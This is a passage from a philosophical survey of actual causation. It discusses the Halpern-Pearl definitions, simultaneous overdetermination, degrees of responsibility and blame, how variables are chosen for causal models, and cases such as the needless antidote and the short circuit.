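Choosing a single primary cause is also questionable in the reactor example. Without the rupture, the failed cooling would have heated the core to only 555 degrees by second 26, so the core needed both failures to reach 1,000 degrees by then. The definition selects the cooling failure because it came later, and Khan and colleagues leave earlier contributors to future work. Simultaneous causes are a harder problem, because a history lists actions one after another even when they occur at the same instant. If two rocks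 hit the bottle together, the primary cause is whichever impact is listed first.

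## When two causes act together, is each of them a cause?

When two rocks strike a bottle at the same instant, neither throw preempts the other. The three Halpern-Pearl definitions differ on whether each throw counts as a cause or only the two together do.

Structural-equation accounts differ in how they treat the conjunctive and disjunctive forest fires, which share a causal graph. In both, lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1) and the forest burns (F = 1). The conjunctive fire needs both the lightning and the match, so F = min(L, MD). Either one is enough for the disjunctive fire, so F = max(L, MD).

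In the conjunctive fire, each factor is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under all three definitions. The disjunctive fire has the same structure as the two-arsonist case, with lightning in place of one match. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning is a cause because the fire would depend on it if nobody had dropped the match, and the match is a cause for the same reason. The updated AC2(b) adds only the requirement that the forest also burn when the other factor is still present, which it does.

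The modified definition does not allow us to suppose that one factor was absent while testing the other, so neither the lightning nor the match is a cause by itself. Removing both prevents the fire, so the pair is the cause and each is part of it.

Halpern sees merit in each verdict. Under the older definitions, the lightning is a cause, as most people would say, but both fires have the same list of causes. Under the modified definition, the lists differ, and he suggests that what people call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under that definition.

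Andreas and Guenther are less satisfied. They hold that if two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either bullet is fatal, each shot caused the death. They also find it peculiar that the modified definition does not count the pair as a cause in the conjunctive case, where each event needed the other. The definition does count the pair as a cause when either event would have been enough alone. These verdicts look backwards if "the pair is a cause" means that the two worked together, but they make sense if it means that preventing the effect would have required undoing both.

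### A case between the two

Andreas and Guenther's diagrams include "stubborn" neurons, which fire only when at least two others stimulate them. Suppose a stubborn neuron E has three inputs, A, B and C, and all three fire. No input is necessary, because the other two would have been enough, and none is sufficient by itself.

To show that A is a cause under the original and updated definitions, we set C to 0. Because B is still firing, E then fires if and only if A does. Setting B or E to its actual value changes nothing, and if we leave C at 1, E still fires. Both versions of AC2(b) therefore hold, and by symmetry each of the three inputs is a cause.

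Under the modified definition, A alone is not a cause, because B and C fire regardless. A and B together are a cause, because silencing both leaves only C firing. The same is true of A with C and B with C. The set of all three is not a cause, because it contains smaller sets that are causes.

| Inputs E needs, with all three firing | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
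| One (disjunctive) | each input | only all three together |
| Two | each input | each pair |
| Three (conjunctive) | each input | each input |

In general, if n inputs fire and the effect needs k of them, a cause under the modified definition contains n − k + 1 inputs, the smallest number we would have to turn off to prevent the effect.

### A machine that counts votes

Path-based accounts can also count each overdeterminer as a cause if they use Hitchcock's weaker 2001 definition, which lets off-path variables vary as long as nothing on the path changes. He calls the allowed settings the redundancy range. In the disjunctive fire, setting MD to 0 leaves L and F at 1, so that setting is within the range, and F then depends on L. Ned Hall's 2007 "H-account" puts much the same restriction on the Halpern-Pearl contingencies, which makes the account stricter than AC2(b), as Halpern notes.

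The restriction fails if a variable on the path registers both causes, as in the voting machine counterexample to Pearl's causal beam definition. Removing the second vote changes the machine's total, and the only path from the first vote to the result runs through that total, so neither vote is a cause under the restriction.

If the machine showed only whether anyone had voted in favour, its reading would stay the same and each vote would again be a cause. It is hard to believe that what the machine shows affects what a vote caused. The problem also arises without machines, since two bullets usually leave two wounds, and lightning and a match together may start a hotter fire than either would alone.

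### Singly, jointly or indeterminately

Philosophers disagreed about these cases before the formal definitions appeared. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, uses "individualism" for the view that each of two simultaneous rocks causes a window to shatter, and "collectivism" for the view that only the two together do. He reports that J. L. Mackie and Lewis found intuition unclear here and chose collectivism on theoretical grounds. The but-for test implies collectivism, since the shattering depended on neither throw alone. Mackie required a cause to belong to every minimally sufficient condition that occurred, meaning every set of actual conditions that guarantees the effect and has no unnecessary members. Each throw belongs to one such set but not to another, so neither qualifies. Lewis's later ideas support individualism, since each throw influences how the window shatters and the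 shattering quasi-depends on each.

Schaffer defends individualism partly by arguing that each throw does what we expect of a cause. Someone who knows only that one rock is on its way can predict that the window will break. A judge would blame each vandal for the broken window, not merely for trying to break it. Schaffer adds that a faster throw would have broken the window sooner, but this shows only that each throw affected when the window broke, which a collectivist can accept.

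Schaffer's argument from preemption is stronger. He thinks that a preempting cause counts because a complete process connects it to the effect, while the backup's process stops short. When two rocks land together, both processes run to completion, so both throws should count. Preempting causes also fail the but-for test, so failing it cannot be a good reason to exclude overdetermining causes. But the argument fits poorly with Schaffer's own trumping cases, in which nothing interrupts the sergeant's order and he still denies that it caused the advance.

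Schaffer also asks what one rock contributed on the collectivist view. If it contributed nothing, the two rocks together have a power that neither has alone. If it contributed its share of the force, that share was enough to break the window by itself, so it seems odd to deny that the throw was a cause. The modified definition avoids this dilemma by counting each throw as part of a cause, so the disagreement with Schaffer is partly about words.

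He thinks collectivist intuitions come from how we describe a case. We tend to think that each of nine riflemen killed the prisoner, but if they are described as one firing squad, we credit the squad. On his view, describing them as a squad directs attention to the whole but doesn't imply that its members aren't causes. According to *Plural Causes*, people do seem able to select several events at once as the main cause.

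Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that overdetermination never really happens. He reasoned that without one of the rocks the window would have shattered slightly differently, so that exact shattering needed both rocks and the case is conjunctive. Schaffer objects that this makes events so fragile that they have too many causes, a problem Lewis had already found. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) also replies to the view that such cases are underdescribed joint causation. Schaffer thinks overdetermination is everywhere. In an example of Mackie's, a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, though part of its head would have been enough. If we give each half of the head its own variable, the modified definition counts the two halves together as the cause. Few people would object, so collectivism seems less strange when the overdeterminers are pieces of one thing.

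A further possibility is that one of the two is the cause but nothing settles which. *What caused what?* (2017) reaches this verdict by measuring how much an output raises the probability of each input's actual state. Suppose both inputs to an "or" gate are on, and all four combinations of inputs were equally likely beforehand. Learning that the output is on raises the probability that a given input was on from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The two inputs tie, so the cause is one or the other, but it is undetermined which. For an "and" gate with both inputs on, the paper counts the pair as the cause.

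These verdicts nearly reverse those of the modified definition. They also fit poorly with the same account's result that the output is an actual effect of each input of the "or" gate. It is strange for both inputs to bring about the output when only one of them can be its cause. Indeterminacy would suit a case in which one bullet struck first and nobody could tell which, but symmetric overdetermination involves no such hidden difference.

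### Unequal contributions

The causes so far have been interchangeable. In an example of Halpern's, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. In the table, each company could have dumped nothing.

| Amount that kills the fish | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
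|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | each company | each company |
| 80 kg | A, and sometimes B | only A |
| 50 kg | each company | only the two together |

Suppose companies A and B both release a pollutant, and B releases 60 kilograms. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause of their death. If it takes 50, either company's pollution would have been enough, so the case is ordinary overdetermination. If it takes 80, A is a but-for cause, because B's 60 kilograms would not have killed the fish. B's pollution is then neither necessary nor sufficient for their death. Under the modified definition, B is not even part of a cause in this case, because A satisfies the definition without B.

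When 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, the older definitions count B as a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, anywhere from 20 to just under 80 kilograms. If A dumped 30, for example, the fish would die if B polluted and live if it did not. If A could dump only 100 kilograms or nothing, these definitions do not count B as a cause. Halpern does not think there is a clear right answer. He notes that B would typically be considered a contributing cause in law, and doubts that B's status should depend on how much A could have dumped.

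*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) shows that the modified definition has the same weakness. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, she alone is the cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, both women would have had to act differently for Bob to survive, so Jane becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options, and proposes treating causes as contributions.

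To make the complaint exact, Dyrkolbotn defines overdetermination and preemption in a way that any theory of causation can use:

- An **overdetermining cause** is an event that the theory counts as a cause but the but-for test does not.
- A **putative cause** is an event that would pass the but-for test if some of the causes the theory recognises had taken other values, perhaps with some non-causes frozen at their actual values.
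- A **preempted cause** is a putative cause that the theory does not count as a cause.

The first definition is broad enough to cover the lightning and the match, but also Suzy's throw when her rock arrives first, which most authors would call a preempting cause. The other two definitions match ordinary usage better. Billy's throw would pass the but-for test if Suzy had not thrown, so it is a putative cause. Since it is not an actual cause under the theory, it is preempted.

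Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption": a theory may treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. The evidence must be a variable that is not a cause and whose value would have been different if the possible cause had made the difference. For Billy, that variable is BH, which records that his rock did not hit the intact bottle. No such variable shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's, so the modified definition violates the principle.

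The verdict also changes if we replace Julie with Mary and Mia, who each give 99 per cent of a lethal dose. Any two of the three doses would kill Bob but no single one would, as in the stubborn neuron case. So Jane is now part of two causes, even though her share of the poison has shrunk.

The updated definition violates the principle in a stranger case. Jane poisons Bob, and June and Julie each give him a dose of an antidote. Two doses of the antidote act like one dose of poison, so Bob would have died even without Jane's poison. To make his death depend on her poison, we have to suppose that neither antidote was given. The updated AC2(b) then requires that Bob still die if we remove only one antidote, but the other one would save him, so the condition fails. The original definition has no such requirement and counts Jane's poison as a cause.

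### Variables for how the fire started

A modeller can make each overdeterminer a full cause under the modified definition by adding variables for how the effect came about. For the disjunctive fire, Halpern adds OL, which is 1 if only the lightning is present, OM, which is 1 if only the match is, and LM, which is 1 if both are. The fire occurs if any of the three equals 1. Since both are present, LM = 1, while OL and OM are 0. If we freeze OL and OM at 0 and remove the lightning, LM becomes 0 and the forest does not burn, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The same goes for the match. Halpern argues that anyone who includes these variables cares how the fire started, and without the lightning it would have started differently.

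Halpern also considers adding OM alone, with F = max(L, OM). The lightning is then a cause under all three definitions, and the match is not even part of a cause. He defends this too, because he says the model reflects an interest only in whether the fire was due to lightning. That is much harder to accept. The equation for OM has the same form as the one for Billy's hit, so the model represents the match as a preempted backup. The order of arrival justified the asymmetry in the rock-throwing case, but nothing justifies it here, and a modeller who added OL instead would make the match the only cause. Dyrkolbotn's principle does not prevent this, because OM = 0 would pass as evidence that something blocked the match.

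Such variables are easier to justify when the situation itself has distinct mechanisms. In an example from Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first dissents, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so they go.

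The first vote is a but-for cause, but the second is not, because if the second voter had voted the other way, the first would have been alone against the other four and would still have won. In the simplest model, the original and updated definitions count all five votes as causes, including the three against. The modified definition counts the second vote only as part of a cause that also includes one of the opposing votes.

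Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, adds a variable for each rule that records what the rule dictates or that it does not apply. If we change the second vote while holding fixed that the lone-dissenter rule did not apply, the majority decides and there is no round-up. In this model, the second vote is a cause by itself, and the opposing votes are not causes. Halpern calls the added variables "structuring" variables. They need not correspond to any physical object, but a modeller who includes one must accept that it can be set independently.

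### Votes and degrees of responsibility

An all-or-nothing notion of cause seems crude when a vote is won by a large majority. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a measure that he and Hana Chockler introduced for the older definitions. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the effect depends on the cause. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

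If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters have to switch before the result is 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote is decisive. Each voter therefore has degree of responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the six supporters has degree 1, and in a 1,001–0 election each supporter has degree 1/501. The lightning and the match each have degree 1/2 in the disjunctive fire and 1 in the conjunctive fire, so the measure distinguishes the two cases, while the older definitions' lists of causes do not. For inputs of equal weight, the degree is one divided by the number of events in a cause under the modified definition. In the 11–0 election, that number is six.

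These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 2 in the conjunctive fire and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. They also may not reflect how much each party contributed. Suppose that one person controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If the first must cast all 8 the same way, only that person is a cause. If the first can split them, the second has degree 1/2, because one change, such as a 4–4 split, would make the second decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the second controlled one vote and the first a thousand. Halpern suggests using instead the fraction of possible changes that would make a vote decisive. Three of the first person's eight alternatives would make the second decisive, which gives 3/8.

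Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given its beliefs. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and exactly one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. Halpern thinks this could also settle the 80-kilogram case. Company B might deserve some blame because it did not know how much A would dump.

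Elections also raise the question of whose votes count as causes. *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (Livengood 2013) popularized a race in which candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. Under the modified definition, any eight of A's votes are a cause, since switching eight to B would make the result 9–10 and switching seven would not be enough. Halpern's paper gives the number as ten, but AC3 rules out a set that large. Even if a third candidate, C, is added, B's two votes are not part of a cause under this definition, because moving them to C could at best give C as many votes as B already has.

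Livengood's other example is harder for all three definitions. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither votes. Jack would have voted Republican but knew that his vote would make no difference, while Jill, normally a Democrat, was disgusted with the process. If the Republican margin is 91 votes, for example, 45 Republicans switching to the Democrats would reduce it to one, and a Democratic vote from either Jack or Jill would then produce a tie. Both abstentions are therefore causes of the Republican victory under the older definitions, and each is part of a cause under the modified definition.

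Halpern suggests ranking situations by how normal they are. Voting Democrat would be highly abnormal for Jack and quite normal for Jill, so her abstention would be a cause and his would not, or hers would at least be a much better cause. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because Jill's vote would be decisive only if dozens of loyal Republicans also voted Democrat, which is itself abnormal. Alternatively, Halpern suggests making firm preferences exogenous, so that the model represents only whether each person votes. Jill's abstention is then a cause and Jack's is not, but the modeller must decide how firm a preference has to be to count as exogenous.

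## Which variables belong in the model, and which are background?

A modeller who makes Jack's party loyalty exogenous, and so part of the context, rules it out in advance as a cause of the election result. In the Halpern-Pearl definitions, only endogenous variables can appear in causes or effects. AC2 tests a candidate cause by intervening on it, and the formal language allows interventions only on endogenous variables.

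A forest fire needs oxygen. A modeller can represent the oxygen with an endogenous or an exogenous variable, or leave it out and write an equation in which a lit match and dry wood are enough to start a fire. Oxygen can be a cause only if its variable is endogenous, and it then passes the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl think we might want an endogenous oxygen variable if we were studying fires on Mount Everest.

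They apply the same reasoning to an example of Hall's. Billy has a serious but not fatal disease. His doctor forgets to treat him on Monday, and he is still sick on Tuesday. The omission is a but-for cause of his being sick on Tuesday. But the hospital has 100 doctors, and any of the other 99 could have given him the medicine. If the model has no variables for them, their omissions belong to the context and are not causes. If it has an endogenous variable for each, all 100 omissions are but-for causes, and so causes under all three definitions.

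Halpern and Pearl leave the other 99 doctors out of the model to focus on the actions of Billy's own doctor. That is reasonable, but in a model with all 100 doctors, each affects Billy's health in the same way. Billy's doctor differs from the others because the hospital assigned him to Billy, which is a fact about what he was supposed to do.

A modeller can also exclude a factor with the list of allowable settings that Halpern and Pearl used for the noise example. In Sarah McGrath's example, Billy promises to water Suzy's plant but doesn't, and it dies. The plant would have lived if Vladimir Putin had watered it, but a modeller can rule out that possibility as too ridiculous to consider. The modeller would not rule out the possibility that Suzy's sister Maggie watered it, because Maggie has a key and came by to check on things.

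### Two meanings of "exogenous"

Hitchcock and Hall use "exogenous" differently. For them, a variable is exogenous if no other variable in the model determines its value, and an exogenous variable can be a cause.

Suppose a fire needs both dry wood and a lit match, the wood is dry, and someone lights the match. The graph has one arrow from the dryness of the wood to the fire and another from the match to the fire. On Hitchcock and Hall's usage, dryness and the match are both exogenous, and both are but-for causes of the fire. Halpern and Pearl offer a model with the same graph in which dryness is exogenous and the match is endogenous. In that model only the match is a cause, because wet wood would be a different context and their definition holds the context fixed.

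The opposite misreading is worse. A reader used to Hitchcock's terms may take the lightning and the match in the first forest fire to be exogenous. Under the Halpern-Pearl rule, the fire would then have no cause in the model except itself. (The definitions allow an event to cause itself, which Halpern and Pearl find harmless.) Halpern and Pearl avoid this result because they treat the lightning and the match as endogenous. An exogenous variable sets both, but their graphs often omit such variables.

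Adding a hidden exogenous variable behind each starting variable easily translates one usage into the other. But only Halpern and Pearl's usage allows a factor to appear in the equations when it cannot be a cause. On Hitchcock and Hall's usage, a modeller who wants to rule out the dryness as a cause has to leave it out of the model.

### The engineer's switch

The verdict on the engineer's railway switch, which is an example of Hall's, depends on which endogenous variables the model has. S = 1 means that she throws the switch and so sends the train left, and A = 1 means that it arrives. We can model the case in three ways:

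- **Track taken.** A single variable T records which track the train takes. T depends on S, and the train arrives whatever the value of T.
- **Blocked tracks.** LB and RB record whether the left and right tracks are blocked. Neither is. The train arrives if the track it is sent down is clear.
- **Tracks travelled.** LT and RT record whether the train goes down the left and right tracks, so LT = S, RT = 1 − S and A = max(LT, RT).

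| Model | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Track taken | the switch is not a cause | not a cause |
| Blocked tracks | a cause | part of a cause |
| Tracks travelled | a cause | a cause |

In the first model, no setting of the variables stops the train. In the third model, the switch is a cause under all three definitions, because the arrival depends on the switch when RT is held fixed.

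In the second model, we can suppose under the original and updated definitions that the right track was blocked. The train then arrives only if the engineer throws the switch. AC2(b) also holds, because the state of the right track makes no difference once she has thrown the switch.

The modified definition does not allow that supposition, so Halpern says the example is no longer a problem. However, the train would not have arrived if the engineer had left the switch alone and the right track had been blocked, and neither change alone would have stopped it. So S = 1 and RB = 0 together are a cause, and throwing the switch is part of it. Since Halpern thinks people often call such parts causes, the example is hard to dismiss.

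Schumacher pointed out in 2014 that a similar problem arises if both tracks are blocked and the train does not arrive. Under the original and updated definitions, throwing the switch is a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because we can suppose the right track was clear. We cannot dismiss this supposition as far-fetched, since clear tracks are more normal than blocked ones. Under the modified definition, the left blockage is a cause by itself, and throwing the switch is part of a cause along with the right blockage.

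### Is this a feature?

Halpern and Pearl ask whether a change of representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" They argue that two variables for the tracks represent two mechanisms that can fail independently. If we forbid every setting in which the train is not on the track that the switch selects, the verdict is the same as in the first model.

Hall used the tracks-travelled model as a counterexample to structural-equation accounts, because he thought the engineer's act did not cause the arrival, whatever variables we use to describe it. I think he has the stronger argument about that model. Someone can include LT and RT just to record where the train went, without believing that a track could fail. The blocked-tracks model is different because it adds a real possibility that the first model left out.

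Halpern and Pearl defend making causation relative to a model. They say this rightly focuses the argument on whether one model represents the situation better than another, and that lawyers already argue this way. Halpern and Hitchcock add that only the choice of variables is subjective, since the world determines which equations are correct once the variables are chosen. They imagine four experts who explain the same serious traffic accident differently. An engineer blames the road design, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup.

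This defence works well for the accident, because the experts do not contradict one another. If the crash needed all four factors, one model could include all of them and count each as a cause. The defence works less well for the railway, where one model counts the switch as a cause and another doesn't.

Under Hitchcock's 2001 definition, causation is not relative to a model, because an active route in one appropriate model is enough to make something a cause. But then oxygen is a cause of every fire, as long as a model that includes it is appropriate, so the verdict on oxygen depends on what "appropriate" means.

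### Rules for variables

Halpern and Hitchcock offer several rules for choosing variables, including that the values of a single variable should exclude one another and that the values of different variables should not be logically related. For example, if Martha says hello loudly, a model should not have one variable for whether she says hello and another for whether she says it loudly, because no intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it.

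Their rules also cover what a variable presupposes. If Jones dies suddenly just before his 80th birthday, the but-for test seems to make his birth a cause of his death. But if a variable D is 1 when he dies then and 0 when he lives on, both values presuppose that he was born. D has no value if he was never born, so the model cannot count his birth as a cause.

Poorly chosen variables can also make a model's predictions about interventions false. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. If a single variable is 0 for no fire, 1 for a May fire and 2 for a June fire, his trip and this variable depend on each other, so the model is cyclic. It also implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Using separate variables for the May and June fires avoids the problem.

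Hall's rules for variables are similar. He also requires the equations to be true, which on his view of models means that every counterfactual they imply is true.

These rules exclude the tracks-travelled model, but they may exclude too much if applied strictly. For example, in the timed model of Suzy and Billy, H₂ = 1 (a rock hits the whole bottle at time 2) is incompatible with BS₁ = 1 (the bottle was already broken at time 1).

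The rules also do little to stop a modeller from adding far-fetched possibilities. In a case that Eric Hiddleston suggested to Halpern and Pearl, a factory machine severs Fred's finger. Surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works perfectly. In the simplest model, the accident did not cause the finger to work, because it would have worked anyway. But a modeller could add variables for whether Larry, a loan shark, is waiting outside to cut off the finger and throw it away, and for whether he does so. Larry isn't waiting, but if he had been, the accident would have saved the finger by sending Fred to hospital first. The accident is then a cause of the working finger under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, the accident and Larry's absence together are a cause.

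Halpern and Pearl would let the modeller forbid the setting in which Larry is waiting, unless such attacks are common. That gives a sensible answer, but no rule about variables explains why Larry should be left out.

### Do the verdicts settle down?

Since we can always add another variable to a model, Halpern and Hitchcock asked what happens to a causal verdict as the model grows. If the verdict stays the same from some model onwards, that would be a strong reason to accept that model. If it kept changing, a lawyer could reject any model the other side relied on by adding variables.

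They suggested that a new variable matters only if it creates a new path to the effect. This is not true of the original definition. In the loaded-gun case, the variable for whether B's gun goes off lies on the existing paths from the loading and the shooting to the prisoner's death, so it adds no path. But when the model includes it, loading the gun is no longer a cause.

Halpern's 2014 paper on stability addresses the choice of variables using conservative extensions. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if the two agree about the result of every intervention on the smaller model's variables. He proves that even when each model conservatively extends the last, the verdict can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often.

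The rock-throwing example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a trap that nobody has set. If someone had set it, it would have caught both rocks and smashed the bottle itself if and only if Billy threw. G = 1 if the trap is set and K = 1 if it goes off, so both are actually 0. Each row of the table adds variables to those in the rows above it.

| Variables added | The bottle shatters if | Billy's throw, original and updated definitions | Billy's throw, modified definition |
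|---|---|---|---|
| ST, BT | either child throws | a cause | part of a cause |
| SH, BH | either rock hits | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| G | G = 0 and either rock hits, or G = 1 and Billy throws | a cause | part of a cause |
| K | G = 0 and either rock hits, or G = 1 and K = 1 | not a cause | not part of a cause |

In the third row, we can suppose that the trap was set. The bottle then shatters if and only if Billy throws, even if we return BH to 0, so his throw is a cause under both the original and updated definitions. In the fourth row, we can return K to its actual value of 0, and then the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so AC2(b) fails. A second trap would make his throw a cause again, and adding a variable for whether that trap goes off would make it no longer a cause.

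Under the modified definition, whether Billy's throw is part of a cause also keeps changing as the model is extended. But a single event that is a cause by itself remains one in every conservative extension. Suzy's throw is a cause in the second row because the bottle survives if we freeze BH at 0 and set ST to 0. This intervention involves only variables already in the model, so it has the same result in every later model.

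This advantage of the modified definition holds in only one direction. A new variable can still turn a non-cause into a cause, as LT and RT do for the engineer's switch. Halpern proves that the alternation stops under suitable assumptions about normality, because a new variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause but no later variable can change it back.

### Taking variables out

Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021) holds that a verdict about causation should not change when we remove inessential variables from the model.

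Freezing fails this requirement. If we treat the firing of the backup cell A in the early preemption network as background, the equations are B = 1 − C, D = C and E = max(B, D). Freezing B makes E depend on C, so C is a cause. But B only passes on what C does. If we remove B, the last equation becomes E = max(D, 1 − C), and E fires whenever C does not, whatever we freeze. C is then no longer a cause under the modified definition, although the network is the same.

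On Gallow's account, a cause transmits a departure from default behaviour to its effect. Roughly, we test for this by following a path from one event to the other and checking each link. The later variable must have departed from its default, and that departure must depend on the earlier variable's departure when the other variables in the later variable's equation are held at their actual values.

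Suppose that silence is the default for a cell and firing is a departure from it. In the reduced network, D fires because C does. If we hold C at its actual value of 1, E depends on D, because setting D to 0 gives E = max(0, 0) = 0. The departure therefore passes from C through D to E, and C is a cause. The same path works in the full network, which includes B, because B is silent. The backup A also fires in that network, but it is not a cause, because B is the next cell on its path and stays silent, so no departure passes from A to E.

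This is like Lewis's chain of dependences, except that each link is tested with the other inputs fixed. It therefore also works for late preemption, where the shattering depends on Suzy's hit when we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit. Without the requirement of a departure, the falling boulder would again count as a cause of the hiker's survival. Survival is presumably the default, so it is not a departure that the boulder could have transmitted.

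We cannot remove every variable in this way. If we also remove D from the reduced network, the equation becomes E = max(C, 1 − C), which always equals 1, and the model no longer contains any evidence that C affected E. A theory of this kind must therefore specify which variables are inessential. It must also specify which values are defaults, because the equations do not.

### Causation without causal models

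Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, keep the idea behind the modified definition but drop the variables and equations. They need only a framework that says which counterfactuals are true, such as the possible-worlds theories of Lewis and Stalnaker. Roughly, A is a cause of B relative to a language L if:

- **AC1′.** A and B are both true.
- **AC2′.** Some sentence C in L is true, and if A had been false and C true, B would have been false.
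- **AC3′.** A is minimal.

C replaces the frozen variables. For Suzy's throw, C can be "Billy's rock does not hit the bottle". For Billy's throw, the matching sentence would be "Suzy's rock does not hit the bottle", which is false, so AC2′ does not allow it.

Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition if the language L contains only conjunctions of statements that a variable has a certain value. Richer languages allow causes that the Halpern-Pearl definitions exclude, such as "A or B" or a person's belief that a vaccine works. The framework can also permit backtracking, in which we change the past to fit the supposition.

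We still have to decide which truths may be held fixed, so the choice of the language L matters as much as the choice of variables did. If L has no sentence about whose rock hit the bottle, we cannot use that fact in AC2′ to pick out Suzy's throw. If L is too rich, the test becomes trivial. For example, if C can be any sentence built with "or" and "not", it can be "A or not B", which is true whenever A is. If A had been false and this sentence true, B would have been false, so any two events that occurred would satisfy AC2′.

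## Can cases with the same equations have different causes?

Assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and leaves it out of Victim's coffee. Bodyguard puts in an antidote that would have neutralised any poison. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock, who adapted the story from one of Hiddleston's, finds it very odd to say that the antidote prevented Victim's death, because Victim's life was never at risk.

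Let N = 1 if there is no poison in the coffee, G = 1 if Bodyguard gives the antidote, and S = 1 if Victim survives. Victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so S = max(N, G), and both N and G are 1. The equation for the disjunctive forest fire was F = max(L, MD), with L and MD both 1. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the two models differ only in their variable names. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the antidote exactly as it treats the lightning, even though people readily call the lightning a cause of the fire.

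Swapping 0 and 1 changes none of the verdicts of the three Halpern-Pearl definitions, because the numbers have no meaning in these definitions. So 1 can stand for an absence of poison, though this may seem artificial.

### A threat that brings its own remedy

Early preemption has a double too. In a network of Hall's that he calls a short circuit, cells A and C both fire, and the equations are:

- D = C and B = C
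- F = min(D, 1 − B)
- E = min(A, 1 − F)

D stimulates F, which would otherwise keep E from firing, but B inhibits F. C therefore starts a threat to E through D and cancels it through B. E fires, and would have fired even if C had been silent, because there would have been no threat. Hall concludes that C did not cause E to fire.

If we hold D at 1 and set C to 0, F fires but B and E do not. E therefore depends on C when D is held fixed, and the same method solved early preemption. The two structures match if we treat A as background in both networks and let T = 1 − D stand for the absence of a threat in the short circuit.

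| | Early preemption | Short circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fires if and only if C does | D | B |
| Equals 1 if and only if C is silent | B, the backup | T, the absence of a threat |
| Equation for E | E = max(D, B) | E = max(B, T) |

Hitchcock gives a version with people. Assistant Bodyguard wants a promotion and arranges with his friend Buddy to fake a foiled assassination. Assistant puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, and Buddy adds poison only because the antidote is already there. Victim survives, as he would have if Assistant had done nothing. But if we hold fixed that Buddy poisoned the coffee and remove the antidote, Victim dies. With the same letters as before, N = 1 − G and S = max(G, N). The same equations describe a case in which an assassin poisons a victim and a backup would otherwise have done so.

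In the contrived poisoning, many people deny that Assistant's antidote caused Victim to survive, but Hitchcock reports that some think it did and many have no clear view. The case is therefore weaker evidence against a definition of actual causation than the needless antidote is.

### What the Halpern-Pearl definitions decide

The table also includes another of Hall's cases, the non-existent threat. A cell C fires and would have blocked a threat from cell B, but B does not fire, so there is no threat to block.

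| Candidate cause | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, disjunctive fire | a cause | part of a cause |
| Needless antidote | a cause | part of a cause |
| C, non-existent threat | a cause | part of a cause |
| C, early preemption | a cause | a cause |
| C, short circuit | a cause | a cause |
| Antidote, contrived poisoning | a cause | a cause |

The original and updated definitions count the needless antidote as a cause because they let us suppose that the assassin used his poison. The modified definition does not allow this, because he didn't use it. In the contrived poisoning, however, the poison is in the coffee, so holding it at its actual value is enough to make the antidote count as a cause even under the modified definition.

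The modified definition only partly succeeds even with the needless antidote. It counts the antidote and the assassin's restraint together as a cause, which Halpern finds not so unreasonable, because Victim would have died if both had been missing. But the lightning is also only part of a cause, and Halpern's explanation of why people still call the lightning a cause would apply equally to the antidote.

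### Hall's reductions

Hall responds by adding information that the equations lack. He distinguishes a variable's default value, which it has when nothing acts on it, from its deviant values. A neuron's default is again silence. Roughly, a reduction of a situation is another context of the same model in which every variable has either its actual value or its default. C is a cause of E if E depends on C in some reduction.

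In early preemption, if A does not fire, C, D and E still fire, as they actually did. This situation is a reduction, and E depends on C in it, so C is a cause. E would depend on A only if C did not fire, but then B would fire. B did not actually fire, and firing is not its default, so that situation is not a reduction and A is not a cause.

In the short circuit, E does not depend on C when A fires, and E never fires when A is silent, so no reduction makes C a cause. The needless antidote is not a cause either, because poisoning the coffee is neither what happened nor the default, so no reduction can include it. The lightning is a cause because we may suppose that nobody dropped the match, in which case the fire depends on the lightning.

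This rule distinguishes the cases in both pairs, but it needs a variable for whatever makes the backup ready to act. If we treat A as background in early preemption, the only possible change is to silence C, which makes B fire. E then doesn't depend on C in any reduction, so the rule wrongly fails to count C as a cause. Gallow's account, which also uses defaults, avoids this problem. It still doesn't count C as a cause in the short circuit, because both paths from C to E pass through the silent cell F.

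### Self-contained networks

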